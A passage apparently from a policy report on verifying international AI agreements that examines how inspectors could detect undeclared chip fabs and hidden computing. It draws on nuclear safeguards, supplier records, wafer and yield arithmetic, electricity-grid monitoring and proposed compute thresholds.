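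At a declared fab, inspectors would compare several independent figures: wafer counts from instruments on the machines, material use from purchase records, and gate checks of what left. To find hidden rooms, they would compare the building with its declared design, preferably during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

The gate checks come from the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. At designated factories, inspectors could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any departing vehicle big enough to hold a banned missile. Baker notes that New START, a later US-Russian treaty, dropped this kind of monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. Gate checks would work better for machines entering a fab than for chips leaving one. A lithography machine is too large to get through a gate unnoticed, but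 one person can carry a case of 25 wafers, which would hold up to 1,500 AI processors at 60 large dies per wafer.

Inspectors would also take random samples of registered chips and ask to see them. The number of checks they need for a 90% chance of noticing that some are missing depends on the share that has gone:

*checks = log(0.1) ÷ log(1 − share missing)*

If 10,000 out of a million registered chips are missing, about 230 random checks are enough to detect the loss. Baker calculates that even in an extreme case with 2.5 billion chips in use, inspectors could detect 10,000 missing ones with about 580,000 checks a year. But these checks sample chips from a register, so they cannot detect chips that were never on it. If an undeclared fab made the 10,000 chips, inspectors would find all 230 of the registered chips they checked where they should be.

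Finding an undeclared fab therefore requires a different kind of search, in which inspectors arrive only at the end. Suppose a chemical company's records show regular deliveries of a light-sensitive coating to a firm that has declared no fab. Analysts could check satellite images of the delivery address and ask who had sold the firm its machines. If the evidence still pointed to chipmaking, another member state could request a challenge inspection. The search would never begin if the firm bought its supplies through a declared fab that made phone chips.

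Hidden chips are of little use until someone runs them, so Baker also proposes that inspectors and intelligence agencies look for undeclared data centres and for undeclared chips in known ones. Counting these checks and human sources, Baker finds at least five layers of defence against anyone trying to acquire and use many chips at undeclared locations, and tentatively considers the whole system "highly reliable".

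The detailed version of that claim is more cautious about fabs. Baker lists the measures that seem capable of catching at least 90% of attempts to get chips to undeclared places: instruments on the machines, checks for undeclared machines, sampling of registered chips, and a waiting period before owners may destroy old chips. None of these is a measure for finding an undeclared fab as such, although watching suppliers would help with both problems. Baker also argues that similar methods worked very well in nuclear arms control, but this better supports counting at declared sites than finding undeclared ones, for which Baker's own tally mostly credits intelligence agencies.

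Cost is unlikely to stop inspectors from visiting declared fabs. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, while Baker found that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each reported fewer than 20 modern plants.

### How the later proposals divide the work

Most later proposals focus on data centres or chips and cover fabs more briefly. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect forbidden AI training and data centres, one of which is inspecting chip plants. Baker then led a larger project at RAND, an American research organisation. The resulting paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), draws on 18 expert interviews and proposes six largely independent ways of checking how companies use thousands of AI chips: security features in the chips, two kinds of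 monitoring device attached to them, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

| Proposal | What states or companies must declare | Who looks for undeclared sites | Who may visit | Confidence claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | AI chips and the machines that make them | National intelligence agencies | International inspectors, including on challenge inspections | Tentatively "highly reliable" as a whole |
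| Wasil and colleagues | Left to the agreement | National governments | National or international inspectors, if the host agrees | No single method is foolproof |
| Scher and Thiergart | AI chips, data centres and key chip production plants | Intelligence agencies and an international body | International inspectors | A covert supply chain appears "very difficult"; low confidence in most ratings |
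| Scher and colleagues | Groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents | The United States and China separately, with a joint technical body | Inspectors under the technical body; members on challenge inspections | The supply chain is hard to copy secretly, with China as a caveat |
| Baker and colleagues | Ownership and use of large groups of AI chips | National intelligence agencies, helped by whistleblowers and interviews | Inspectors checking samples of chips | Achievable after more research; effectiveness of intelligence and whistleblowers "unclear" |

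The proposals' declaration rules differ most in how they treat chipmaking machines. To hide a fab, a state that had to list every lithography machine would have to lie about specific machines that a foreign supplier had probably recorded. If it had to report only its large data centres, it could leave out the fab without lying. Baker and colleagues would track chips from the factory until they are destroyed, but that record begins at a factory inspectors already know about.

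The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, would have a technical body monitor any plant that it determined was making AI chips or could potentially make them. The word "potentially" could extend monitoring to a phone-chip factory whose owners said they had no interest in AI. However, the draft leaves the definition of an AI chip plant and the monitoring methods to an annex that nobody has written. Chinese manufacturers have already renamed a process after a change in American rules, so which fabs inspectors could see would depend largely on the annex's wording.

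The draft's article on chip production also sets no deadline for reporting a new fab. Iran used a dispute over such a deadline to argue that it had reported Fordow on time. A fab takes years to build and equip, and inspectors would learn much more by watching construction than by arriving once the machines were running.

All of these proposals leave much of the search to national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues argue against giving the job to an international body because states have already spent decades building up their intelligence services, and an international agency allowed to spy would expose its members to a new risk. They suggest that countries with weaker services could rely on those with stronger ones. For example, other members might trust the United States and China to watch each other, because each has an interest in exposing the other's violations.

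That arrangement works better between two rivals than in other cases. The United States might be reluctant to expose a hidden fab in an allied country. A third state would also have to judge accusations between the United States and China without seeing the evidence behind them. The nuclear tips mostly concerned countries much weaker than the one supplying them, but the two governments best able to supply tips about fabs would also be the two that others most wanted to check.

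Wasil and colleagues go through the intelligence methods one at a time and say how a violator might defeat each.

| Method | What it could reveal | How a violator might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Heat and construction | Building underground or hiding the cooling |
| Customs records | Unusual imports of hardware or raw materials | Making chips locally or using older ones |
| Financial records | Large purchases of specialised equipment | Buying through shell companies |
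| Whistleblowers | Projects known to staff, contractors or neighbours | Keeping the group small and secretive |

Wasil and colleagues list chip plants among the things that satellites could detect, but the signs they describe, such as cooling units and heat from processors, are those of data centres. Fabs also have large cooling systems, but so do many other factories. Scher and Thiergart warn that satellites may struggle to tell a data centre from another industrial building, and a fab would probably be just as hard to identify. Customs records have a more basic weakness. Wasil and colleagues note that local manufacture could evade them, and an undeclared fab would be manufacturing locally.

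People who work on a project are harder to disguise. As a model for rewarding whistleblowers, Wasil and colleagues point to an American programme that pays people who report securities fraud 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. In one case, three informants shared $83 million after exposing how the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. A government hiding a fab could stop its staff from contacting anyone abroad, so Wasil's group and Baker's recommend regular in-person meetings between inspectors and employees.

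Such meetings would help most at a declared fab. A person with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a change to a chip's design, because it needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail. Workers at an undeclared fab would not be on any list of people to interview, so Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping track of the hundreds or thousands of specialists whose skills a secret project would need. Engineers on China's EUV project reportedly worked under false names, which would make them harder to track, but people close to the project still talked to reporters.

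Wasil and colleagues think inspectors inside a fab could estimate the maximum number of chips it might be making from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. If they found an EUV machine, they would quickly know what kinds of chip the plant could produce. They could also take sample chips partway through production to check for required features. Scher and Thiergart propose adding cameras, stock audits and interviews with employees.

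None of this helps if the host government refuses entry. The draft agreement is stricter about refusal than the nuclear rules, at least for known plants, because it requires AI chip production to stop wherever the technical body cannot monitor it. This would put the burden on the owner of a closed fab, whereas the IAEA had to persuade its Board that access to North Korea's waste sites was essential. For ambiguous evidence, Baker and colleagues describe responses that escalate from asking for clarification and investigating a specific concern to demanding a temporary halt or imposing partial penalties.

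Taiwan would need special arrangements, because it has the most important fabs and most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is outside the NPT but accepts IAEA inspections through a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. They suggest a similar agreement for chips.

### How difficult a secret chip supply chain would be

Confidence in these proposals depends heavily on the belief that nobody could build a chip industry in secret. Scher and Thiergart state this belief most directly, writing that "covertly building a chip supply chain appears very difficult". They think international rules and whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect an attempt.

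Their reasons are mostly about how concentrated chip production is. Besides the dependence on ASML, fewer than 20 plants fabricate the newest AI chips, and few people know how to design and run them. Scher and Thiergart conclude that tracking critical equipment would probably make it feasible to prevent covert production "for years". The draft agreement relies on much the same facts and adds that there are few memory makers, but its notes warn against overstating the concentration because China has a domestic supply chain.

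Scher and Thiergart rate the practicality of inspecting fabs and of using intelligence to look for unregistered plants as "high", and estimate that these measures would take less than a year to set up. They rate tracking raw materials and components as "medium" and estimate one to three years, partly because it is unclear whether the materials are specific enough to AI chips to be worth tracking.

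A "high" rating means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological obstacle to starting the work. It doesn't measure how likely the work is to find a hidden fab. They also assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which they call a very optimistic assumption. They describe the ratings as quick, preliminary estimates and have low confidence in most of them.

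The argument also overlooks that a violator may not need to rebuild the entire supply chain in secret, which would indeed be very hard. A hidden fab could get its wafers and chemicals through a legal fab, take memory from a declared plant that under-reported its output, and send its dies to an ordinary packaging line at night. The government would then have to hide one factory and several false entries in records. That would still be difficult, and inspectors could discover any of the false entries, but the small number of EUV suppliers or memory makers does not show how difficult it would be.

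Supplier records are most useful when the supplier and the buyer answer to different governments. Iran imported uranium in 1991 but admitted it only after the country that sold it had confirmed the shipment. ASML's records could likewise confirm shipments of lithography machines to a fab in China. But if a Chinese company made the machines, a government trying to deceive inspectors could falsify both companies' records.

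The draft agreement would require its Executive Council, led by the United States and China, to unanimously approve every transfer of AI chipmaking equipment, including sales within a single country. This would let each of the two countries veto the other's expansion, but a country that expected its requests to be rejected would have a stronger reason to develop tools secretly at home.

Future AI could also make undeclared fabs harder to find. Scher and Thiergart worry that very capable systems might help a violator find other ways to make chips, bypassing the suppliers that inspectors watch. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people needed for AI development, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers. They were writing about AI companies, but a fab that ran with a smaller staff would also have fewer potential whistleblowers.

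The agreement among these five works is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent ones, because a small group of researchers wrote them. Baker led two, Aaron Scher led two, and Peter Barnett co-wrote both the draft agreement and the paper with Wasil. They mostly reason from the same facts about ASML, TSMC and the memory makers, so a mistake about how much those bottlenecks constrain a determined government would affect all of their conclusions.

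Experiments could provide better evidence. Wasil and colleagues propose exercises in which one team devises a way to hide a violation, another looks for ways to catch it, and the first then tries again. For fabs, one team could disguise an imaginary plant's purchases in real customs and sales records and see whether analysts noticed. IAEA staff tested short-notice visits at real nuclear sites before governments agreed to the Additional Protocol's two-hour notice rule. None of these researchers reports a comparable trial for finding a hidden fab.

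## 2026: estimates of how much hidden chip production could escape detection

Iran's Fordow enrichment plant was far too small to fuel a power reactor but big enough to make material for bombs. A hidden fab would be similarly dangerous if it could make enough chips to matter while staying small enough to escape notice. Three works from 2026 estimate how much computing power could stay hidden, but they mainly cover existing chips and contain much less about what an unknown fab could add.

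### An enrichment plant and a fab compared

A commercial fab is far bigger than Fordow. In May 2020 TSMC announced a fab in Arizona that would process 20,000 wafers a month, cost about $12 billion and employ more than 1,600 people. The company has since enlarged the project considerably, but the original plan is fairly typical of an advanced fab.

| | Small enrichment plant | Advanced commercial fab |
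|---|---|---|
| Floor area | About 3,000 m² | About 38,000 m² of cleanroom |
| Average electricity use | About 70 kW | 150 MW or more at the largest sites |
| Water | Little beyond cooling | Millions of litres a day |
| Specialised machines | About 3,000 centrifuges, nearly all alike | Hundreds of machines of many kinds |
| Building time | Under 20 months for North Korea's hall at Yongbyon | About three years |

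The first two figures for the enrichment plant are rough estimates. The floor area is based on one square metre per centrifuge, including aisles. Modern commercial plants use about 50 kilowatt-hours of electricity per separative work unit. If Fordow's early machines needed five times as much, producing 2,400 units a year would take about 70 kW on average, roughly what 60 American homes use. Iran has not published comparable figures for the plant's cost or staff.

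The figure for the fab's floor area comes from another TSMC plant, Fab 18 in Taiwan. TSMC said in 2018 that Fab 18 would have more than 160,000 square metres of cleanroom, the dust-free space where machines process wafers, and would make over a million wafers a year. The Arizona plan was for about a quarter of that output. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) lists semiconductor fabs among roughly fifty American industrial sites that draw an average of 150 MW or more. Such a site uses about 2,000 times as much electricity as the enrichment plant.

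### Which signs identify a fab

Most of what an outsider can see of a fab shows only that it is a large factory. Koopmanschap and Barten list fabs alongside smelters, paper mills and chemical plants as places that use a lot of electricity day and night. Cooling towers don't distinguish a fab either, since 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres in the United States have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings.

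That difference helps analysts find data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs a row of cooling towers, which look odd beside such a small building. A commercial fab's cooling equipment looks normal because the building is large.

| Sign | Where else it occurs |
|---|---|
| Large, steady electricity use | Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, data centres |
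| Cooling towers | Most kinds of large plant |
| Filtered air and very pure water | Drug and display factories |
| Deliveries of silane and other hazardous gases | Solar-cell and display factories |
| Light-sensitive coatings for the finest patterns | Chip research laboratories |
| EUV or immersion lithography machines | Almost nowhere outside chipmaking |

The signs lower in the table are more specific but harder to see from outside. Analysts would learn about the gases and coatings from suppliers, and about the lithography machines from the manufacturer or a visit. Several of these signs together would be strong evidence of a fab, since a drug factory has no use for silane and a solar-cell factory does not print patterns a few tens of nanometres wide. But analysts could not tell from these signs whether the fab made phone processors or AI accelerators.

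An enrichment plant has fewer outward signs than a chip fab, and neither its electricity use nor its size would draw attention. Inspectors identify it by traces of uranium, as they did at Kalaye Electric.

### How many wafers 100,000 chips would take

A hidden fab would not have to be as large as a commercial one. Its minimum size depends on how many wafers it has to process, which depends in turn on the size of each die and the share that work. The number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer is roughly:

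*dies per wafer = πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)*

Here *d* is the wafer's diameter and *S* is the area of a die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. The processor in Nvidia's H100 measures 814 square millimetres. For a 300 mm wafer, the formula gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 dies. If 60% of them work, each wafer supplies about 38 good processors.

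A Chinese manufacturer without EUV machines would need more wafers to produce the same computing power. Huawei's newest accelerators contain two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. On Epoch AI's figures, the average Huawei accelerator made in 2026 is worth about 0.59 H100-equivalents, so matching 100,000 H100s would take about 170,000 accelerators, or 340,000 dies. The second column below uses the lowest published estimate of SMIC's five-nanometre yield.

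| | H100 die, good process | Huawei die, poor process |
|---|---|---|
| Die area | 814 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 63 | 140 |
| Share that work | 60% | 20% |
| Working dies needed for 100,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 340,000 |
| Wafers needed | About 2,600 | About 12,000 |

At a 30% yield, the second total would fall to about 8,100 wafers.

TSMC's Arizona fab, as originally planned, would have processed 2,600 wafers in four days. Analysts expected SMIC to reach 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and at that rate it would produce the larger total of 12,000 in about six days. SMIC had already processed tens of thousands of wafers of Huawei's main AI die by the time Patel and colleagues described its linked fabs in 2024.

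A manufacturer with a poor process would have a good reason to avoid very large dies. If faults fall at random across the wafer, the share of working dies is:

*yield = e^(−faults per square centimetre × die area in square centimetres)*

A 20% yield on a die of four square centimetres implies about 0.4 faults per square centimetre. At that rate, only about 4% of dies the size of an H100 would work, and making 100,000 working dies would take about 42,000 wafers. Real chips have higher yields because designers build in spare circuits and manufacturers switch off faulty parts. Inspectors estimating a hidden fab's output should not assume that it copies Nvidia's design.

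### How small a hidden fab could be

Making 2,600 wafers a year means making 50 a week. Suppose each wafer needs 15 exposures on an EUV machine that can do 100 an hour. The year's work would take the machine 390 hours, or about 16 days. It would stand idle the rest of the time, along with much of the other equipment. The owner would still need at least one of nearly every kind of machine in a commercial fab, and people who could make them work together.

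The difficulty of hiding a fab therefore has less to do with volume than with complexity. Koopmanschap and Barten judge covert production of leading AI chips infeasible today because of both its complexity and its size, but the calculation above supports the first reason better than the second. A count of lithography machines accurate to within 1% may be good enough for inspectors to estimate a country's total output, but it could miss the one machine that a small hidden fab needs.

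Electricity use would also fall with volume, though by less. A fab that averaged 150 MW and processed 30,000 wafers a month would use about 3,650 kilowatt-hours per wafer. At that rate, 2,600 wafers a year would need only about 1 MW on average. A real plant would probably use several times that, because a cleanroom needs filtered air whether or not the machines are busy. It would still use a small fraction of what a commercial fab does, and many thousands of ordinary businesses have similar loads.

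A finished wafer also needs memory and advanced packaging before it becomes a working accelerator. Each H100 has five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 100,000 of them need 500,000 stacks, and each H100 must be packaged. Inspectors at memory plants might notice 500,000 missing stacks, but only if the stacks left after inspections began. *The H20 Problem*, published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that Huawei stockpiled both dies and high-bandwidth memory before export controls took effect. The seven million stacks that Samsung reportedly sent to China in December 2024 would be enough for 1.4 million H100s. Packaging is harder to stockpile, because a processor has to be made before it can be packaged.

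### Hidden stocks of existing chips

Most of the chips that regulators have lost track of came from well-known fabs. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there, or around 1.5 million H100-equivalents at about 1 kW each. The two estimates are closer than they look, since a newer Nvidia chip can count as more than two H100s and the second estimate may cover a longer period.

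Trade records can reveal some of this traffic afterwards. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to identify three routes by which restricted chips probably reached China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Kondi also traced the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips.

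Smuggled chips are hidden from American officials, but the Chinese government could find many of them if it chose to. If China joined an agreement and declared them, they would no longer be hidden. The same is true of chips it buys legally. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that an American rule from January 2026 could allow up to a million licensed chip exports to China, and the first buyers of those chips would be known.

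Koopmanschap and Barten ask how many chips in the worldwide stock researchers can already trace. They use figures from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million leading AI chips.

| Chips | Number |
|---|---|
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million |
| Attributed to China, without a named owner | 1.12 million |
| Other owners, some known and some not | 3.36 million |

They expect that researchers could also trace much of the 4.5 million in the last two rows. That would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. However, tracing a chip to its owner doesn't necessarily show where it is. Epoch AI had located the buildings for only about 15% of the chips, roughly three million, partly because it looked only for large sites.

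The bound assumes that the traced owners still have the chips and are not hiding them, which is reasonable for an American cloud company but less so for a government preparing to cheat. It also assumes that 20.2 million is the true total. That number comes from the known supply chain, so neither it nor the million chips without a traced owner would include chips from a secret fab.

*Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and put their chips into data centres that each side can audit. Its supplement on covert projects considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before the deal. It gives an 80% chance that such an effort could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States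 unambiguous evidence. This range assumes that American officials carry out the plan competently.

The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents before allowing for detection. In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000, when the world has roughly 200 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that such shares are low because most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to most of the rest. It estimates that 98.5% of chips could be traced. The remaining 1.5% is slightly above the top of the supplement's range, so it is better read as a cautious limit than as a best guess. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, contributed to the scenario, so the estimate is not independent.

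These percentages are informed judgements that nobody has tested by trying to hide chips from investigators. The day after the scenario appeared, Larsen (2026) wrote in *Plan A*, a post asking for further research, that members of the scenario's team had different intuitions about covert projects and remained substantially uncertain.

### What a hidden fab would add

The supplement's range is for the stock when the deal begins. A hidden fab making 100,000 H100-equivalents a year would take 15 years to match the median estimate for diversion. If chips lasted five years, the fab's accumulated stock would never exceed 500,000.

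In the first years of an agreement, inspectors would gain more by tracing existing chips than by looking for new fabs. Looking for fabs would become more important later. A diverted stock shrinks as its chips fail or become obsolete, unless its owner has another source, while a hidden fab can keep making replacements and move to better designs. An agreement meant to last until 2040 would have to deal with both diverted chips and hidden fabs.

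An agreement to control the new chip supply would have to establish that there are no factories beyond the known ones. Astral Codex Ten calls this control "easy" because so few companies and factories are involved, and that is fair for the known factories.

### Looking for hidden computing in electricity records

Hidden chips need electricity, so a search for the sites that use them could find chips from an unknown fab as well as diverted ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, when nobody is trying to hide them. They cite an image-classifying program by Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test and missed all four smaller ones. Four small sites are too few to show more than roughly where the method fails. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if the owner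 is hiding the site, even facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out".

Parshall, of the Canary Institute, examined whether the electricity grid could reveal much smaller sites. Developers can train an AI model without a large data centre by dividing the work among many small groups of chips, or islands, that exchange updates only occasionally. Parshall started with islands of 16 H100-equivalents, the largest group that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered.

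Such an island uses about 16 kW for the computers and 26 kW with cooling, as much as 20 American homes use. Parshall concludes that nobody could run one on an ordinary household connection. But about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW.

An island with its own electricity meter would still stand out because it runs around the clock. Analysts can measure this with the load factor:

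*load factor = average load ÷ peak load*

A typical business that closes at night has a load factor of about 0.5, while a training island's is close to 1. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging more than 50 kW, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. Inspectors could visit the few buildings with load factors that high.

Utilities already do something similar. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, and Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kW, about the same as an island. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the electricity entering each part of its network with what customers' meters recorded, which is the same method as the material balance in nuclear safeguards. A persistent gap showed that someone was taking power in between. BC Hydro eventually reduced the thefts by more than 80%.

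An island behind the meter of a larger business would not show up directly. Parshall assumes that the host would have to use at least five times as much electricity as the island, because an island that used a larger share would attract attention. Inspectors would then have to visit possible hosts until they found at least one island. In many of Parshall's scenarios, a 95% chance of finding one would take about 30,000 visits, roughly as many as the American workplace safety agency makes in a year.

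The number of visits is manageable because a large training run would need many islands, and finding one exposes the project. If *k* hidden sites are scattered among *N* possible ones, inspectors choosing at random need roughly this many visits for a 95% chance of finding at least one:

*visits = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k))*

If 100 of 100,000 candidate sites were hidden facilities, inspectors would need to visit about 3,000 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one were hidden, they would need to visit 95,000. Random visits would therefore be a poor way to look for a hidden fab, which is a single site. Inspectors would first have to shorten the list of candidates with supplier records or other evidence.

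Inspectors looking for a large fab would have fewer sites to check, because few sites use that much power. Parshall estimates that completing a very large training run of 10²⁷ operations at a single site within two years would take about 20,000 H100s and draw 32 MW. Only about fifty industrial sites in the country use enough power to hide that load, and inspectors could visit all of them. A commercial fab averaging 150 MW would be among those sites. A fab using a few megawatts would be one of thousands of businesses with similar loads, and its power use would be as steady as that of many factories.

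The study's findings also depend on who is hiding the chips. Parshall considers well-funded private groups, which a government could order its utilities to help find. Utilities would be less useful to foreign inspectors if the government owned the hidden site, because it could withhold or alter their records. Parshall also does not consider sites that generate their own electricity off the grid. The method therefore seems better suited to a government policing its own territory than to inspectors checking whether that government is cheating.

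### What a significant quantity of chips would be

Nuclear inspectors can compare missing material with a "significant quantity", the amount needed for one bomb. A chip agreement would need a similar threshold before anyone could say whether a fab making 2,600 wafers a year was a serious violation.

Proposed agreements set widely different limits. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits from several of them, including *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). The table converts limits on processing speed into H100-equivalents.

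| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing starts at | Ban on computing clusters starts at | Ban on training starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 | None given | 10²⁴ operations |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | None given | None given | 10²⁵ operations |
| Miotti and colleagues | 100 | 10,000 | 10²⁷ operations |
| Aguirre | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10²⁷ operations |

The differences reflect disagreement about which AI systems are dangerous. A limit on operations can be turned into a number of chips only by adding a length of time:

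*chips needed = total operations ÷ (operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds)*

An H100 can perform almost 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a reasonable rate for training, it performs about 1.25 × 10²² operations a year.

| Training run | H100s needed for one year | Wafers, at 38 working dies each |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 80 | 2 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 800 | 21 |
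| 10²⁶ operations | 8,000 | 210 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 80,000 | 2,100 |

Parshall's figure of 20,000 H100s for the largest run is lower because it allows two years and assumes the chips work almost without interruption. By either calculation, the hypothetical fab could make enough chips in a year for a run of 10²⁷ operations. A run of 10²⁵ would take only 21 wafers, which fit in one standard carrying case.

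The smaller runs could still be dangerous. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of them were among the most capable models in the world at the time. By the figures above, 8,000 H100s could have completed any of those training runs within a year. But the research behind the models also took computing power, which Kaplan called "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A secret project that had the chips but not the methods from that research would be well behind.

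As algorithms improve, fewer chips are needed to reach a given level of AI ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. Parshall uses a threefold annual gain for current conditions and a 50% annual gain for a world in which an agreement restricts AI development. The number of H100s needed for the same result would fall from 8,000 as follows.

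| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5,300 | 3,600 | 2,400 |
| 3 times | 2,700 | 890 | 300 |
| 6 times | 1,300 | 220 | 37 |

At the fastest rate of algorithmic improvement, a single good wafer would be enough after three years. That is an extrapolation, and the gains may not carry over fully to very small projects, because some new methods work well only with a lot of computing power and a model must still fit into the memory of the chips that run it. A secret project would also have to learn of the improvements, which would be easy if researchers published them and hard if an agreement kept them confidential. Still, the range in the table shows that slowing algorithmic improvement could matter as much to inspectors as finding more of the chips.

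Efficiency gains also affect how quickly inspectors must find a violation. A training run that lasts too long is not worth starting, because a later run with better chips and methods would overtake it. Parshall calculates the longest worthwhile run as one divided by the combined yearly growth rates of hardware, algorithms and spending. Under an agreement that slowed all three, the limit is about two years, which Parshall uses as the time allowed for detection. At the current rates for hardware and algorithms alone, it would be less than nine months. The IAEA's detection times serve the same purpose, but they are based on how long it takes to make a bomb, which changes slowly.

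An agreement could deal with the decline by lowering its threshold every year or by starting with a very low one. Scher and colleagues took the second approach, setting the limit at 16 H100-equivalents. This leaves a large margin for better algorithms but brings far more ordinary users under monitoring. For fabs, it would make almost any working production line significant, since one good wafer holds enough H100 processors for two clusters of that size.

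## Where chip production differs from nuclear production

An agreement on chips could give its inspectors most of the powers that the Additional Protocol gave the IAEA. Declarations, equipment export reports, short-notice visits and managed access all have workable counterparts for fabs, and export reports might work better for chipmaking equipment than they do for nuclear equipment. Environmental sampling has no workable counterpart, because chipmaking leaves no residue that reveals AI chip production the way traces of uranium revealed much of what Iran had hidden.

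| Power under the Additional Protocol | Counterpart for fabs | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Expanded declarations | Lists of fabs, mask shops, memory and packaging plants, and chipmaking machines | Fairly well, though most of what states would list also makes ordinary chips |
| Equipment export reports | Tool makers' sales and service records | Very well for foreign machines, poorly for home-made ones |
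| Short-notice visits | The same | Well for finding machines, less well for finding wafers |
| Managed access | Counting wafers without seeing how the fab makes them | Well for counting, poorly for checking circuits |
| Environmental sampling | None; teardown of finished chips is a partial substitute | Badly |

### What states would have to declare

A state could list its fabs, its lithography machines and the workshops that make photomasks, the plates that carry a chip's pattern. The main obstacle is legal, because no international body has the power to demand such a list. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries. It gives a compulsory inventory of computing hardware a low feasibility score for the same reason, though it considers data centres rather than fabs.

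Choosing what belongs on the list is harder. The negotiators of the Additional Protocol favoured equipment that a nuclear process could not run without. Every advanced fab needs lithography machines, but most of these machines make ordinary chips. An EUV machine is a much stronger sign of advanced production, but SMIC makes advanced chips without one. A list limited to EUV machines would miss such fabs, and expanding it to include them would bring in a large part of the world's chip industry.

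Nuclear power is easier to separate from weapons production than AI chip production is from other chipmaking. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries on that basis. The article's claim that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose is too strong, since France recycles plutonium into reactor fuel, but most countries with reactors can do without reprocessing. In a fab, by contrast, the same machines can make phone processors one week and AI accelerators the next, once the operator loads a different set of masks.

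AI chips are also a small part of what fabs make. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, estimates in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that state-of-the-art AI chips were under 1% of chips from the most advanced processes in 2024, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Belfield uses these figures to show that controls would affect few products. For an inspector, they also mean that an advanced fab could hide undeclared AI chips among its much larger lawful output. AI chips' share of wafer area is higher than their share of chips, because a large AI processor has about eight times the area of a phone processor. At that ratio, 1% of the chips would use about 7% of the wafer area. AI chip production has also grown a great deal since 2024.

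Lawful chips have customers, so inspectors can compare a fab's reported output with what those customers bought. Suppose a fab reports making 40 million phone processors, but phone makers have bought only 30 million. A wafer holds about 600 dies of that size, so at a 70% yield the other 10 million would account for about 24,000 wafers. At 38 working dies each, those wafers could instead have supplied about 900,000 processors the size of an H100. The phone chips might be in a warehouse, in which case inspectors could ask to see them.

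### Equipment sales and service records

Export reports should be more useful for finding fabs than for finding nuclear plants because fewer companies make the equipment. According to Belfield, each dual-use item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Inspectors could use a handful of companies' sales records to learn where most of the critical machines went. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests tracking EUV machines and other specialised equipment to identify every relevant fab.

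Owners of chipmaking machines also have to stay in contact with the seller. A lithography machine regularly needs parts, software and trained engineers, while a centrifuge can spin for years without a visit from its manufacturer. The Additional Protocol's export report records a single sale, but a chip agreement could require the supplier to confirm a machine's location every time an engineer serviced it, which would also reveal many resales.

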